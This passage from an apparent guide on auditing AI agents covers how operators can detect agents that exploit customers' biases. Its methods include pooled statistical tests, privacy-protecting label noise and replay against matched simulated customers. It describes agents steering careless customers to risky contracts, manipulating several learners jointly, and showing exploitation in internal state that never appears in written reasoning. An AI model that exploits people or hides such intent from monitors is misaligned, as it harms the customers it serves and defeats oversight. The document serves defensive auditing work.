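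The agents in *ScamWorld* were the victims, so an operator whose agent deals with other language models could also learn from the counterpart's reasoning, if the operator can read it. Written reasoning is an incomplete record even when all of it is available. In the prisoner's dilemma study by Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, estimates of the model's internal state often contained words related to exploitation when its written reasoning contained none.

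Searching for such words will also produce false alarms. A model may mention exploitation when reasoning about the risk of being exploited itself, or when using the word in its machine-learning sense. It may also notice a weakness and not exploit it. *ScamWorld* used the website's record of an agent's actions to judge whether the agent had fallen for a scam. An operator should likewise check whether the model's offer changed after the remark.

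### Brief encounters and privacy

An agent that meets each customer once or twice can still learn what works on customers in general. Detecting this requires comparing data pooled across customers, since no single customer's log is enough. If the agent offers the risky contract to 65% of careless customers and 45% of careful ones, the calculation for test episodes shows that one offer to each of about 93 customers per group is enough to detect the difference.

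Auditing each counterpart separately can miss harm even with plenty of data. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* gives an example in which two learners each want to match the agent's move, while the agent gains when their moves differ from each other. Both learners use an algorithm with no swap regret, but the agent can still manipulate them jointly. An operator would have to examine the combined outcome to notice the manipulation.

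Scoring customers for a bias creates a privacy risk, because a list of people who neglect rare losses can be used to exploit them. The susceptibility predictions in *Attractor Inversion* create the same risk. The operator should keep the scores in a system the agent can't read and delete them once the comparison is done.

The operator can also deliberately make individual scores unreliable, so that nobody who obtained the list could be sure about any one person. Suppose half the customers are careless, and the operator randomly reverses 30% of the labels before storing them. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 65% versus 45% to 59% versus 51%, and the number of customers needed rises from 93 to about 600 per group. A company with thousands of customers can easily meet that requirement. Accidental scoring errors also shrink the gap, so an operator with a crude measure of bias should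 plan for a larger sample even if it doesn't reverse any labels.

### After an alarm

The operator should first check whether the alarm was due to chance, using data collected after it. The data that triggered the alarm are unrepresentative because the operator noticed them for being extreme. If the operator was watching many customers or several signals, the follow-up should test only the customer or signal that triggered the alarm.

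Losses may also have risen because something other than the agent changed. The odds may have shifted, a new product may have attracted different customers, or a competitor may have left the market. The agent is probably not the cause if losses rose by as much among customers who dealt with a human seller or an older version of the agent during the same weeks.

If the alarm survives both checks, the operator can replay the situation against a matched control. This requires the version of the agent running at the time, with its prompt and memory, so the operator has to archive these in advance. The operator fits a simulated customer to the log, because recorded moves can't change when the agent makes a different offer. The operator then removes the bias from a second copy of the simulated customer and lets the agent continue from the same point with each. If the agent is a language model, the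 history in its prompt also has to match the customer it faces, since a record of careless choices would reveal the bias even after it had been removed.

If the agent makes worse offers to the biased copy in the replay and earns more by doing so, the operator can stop giving it customer histories, or retrain it with a penalty for the customer's expected losses, and then repeat the test. If the agent treats both copies alike, it hasn't exploited the bias, but the contract may still be harming customers. If the replay is inconclusive, the operator can hide customer histories from the agent in a larger random share of cases and collect more data. When the odds are known and the contract loses customers money on average without some other benefit to them, the operator should withdraw it from sale while the investigation continues.
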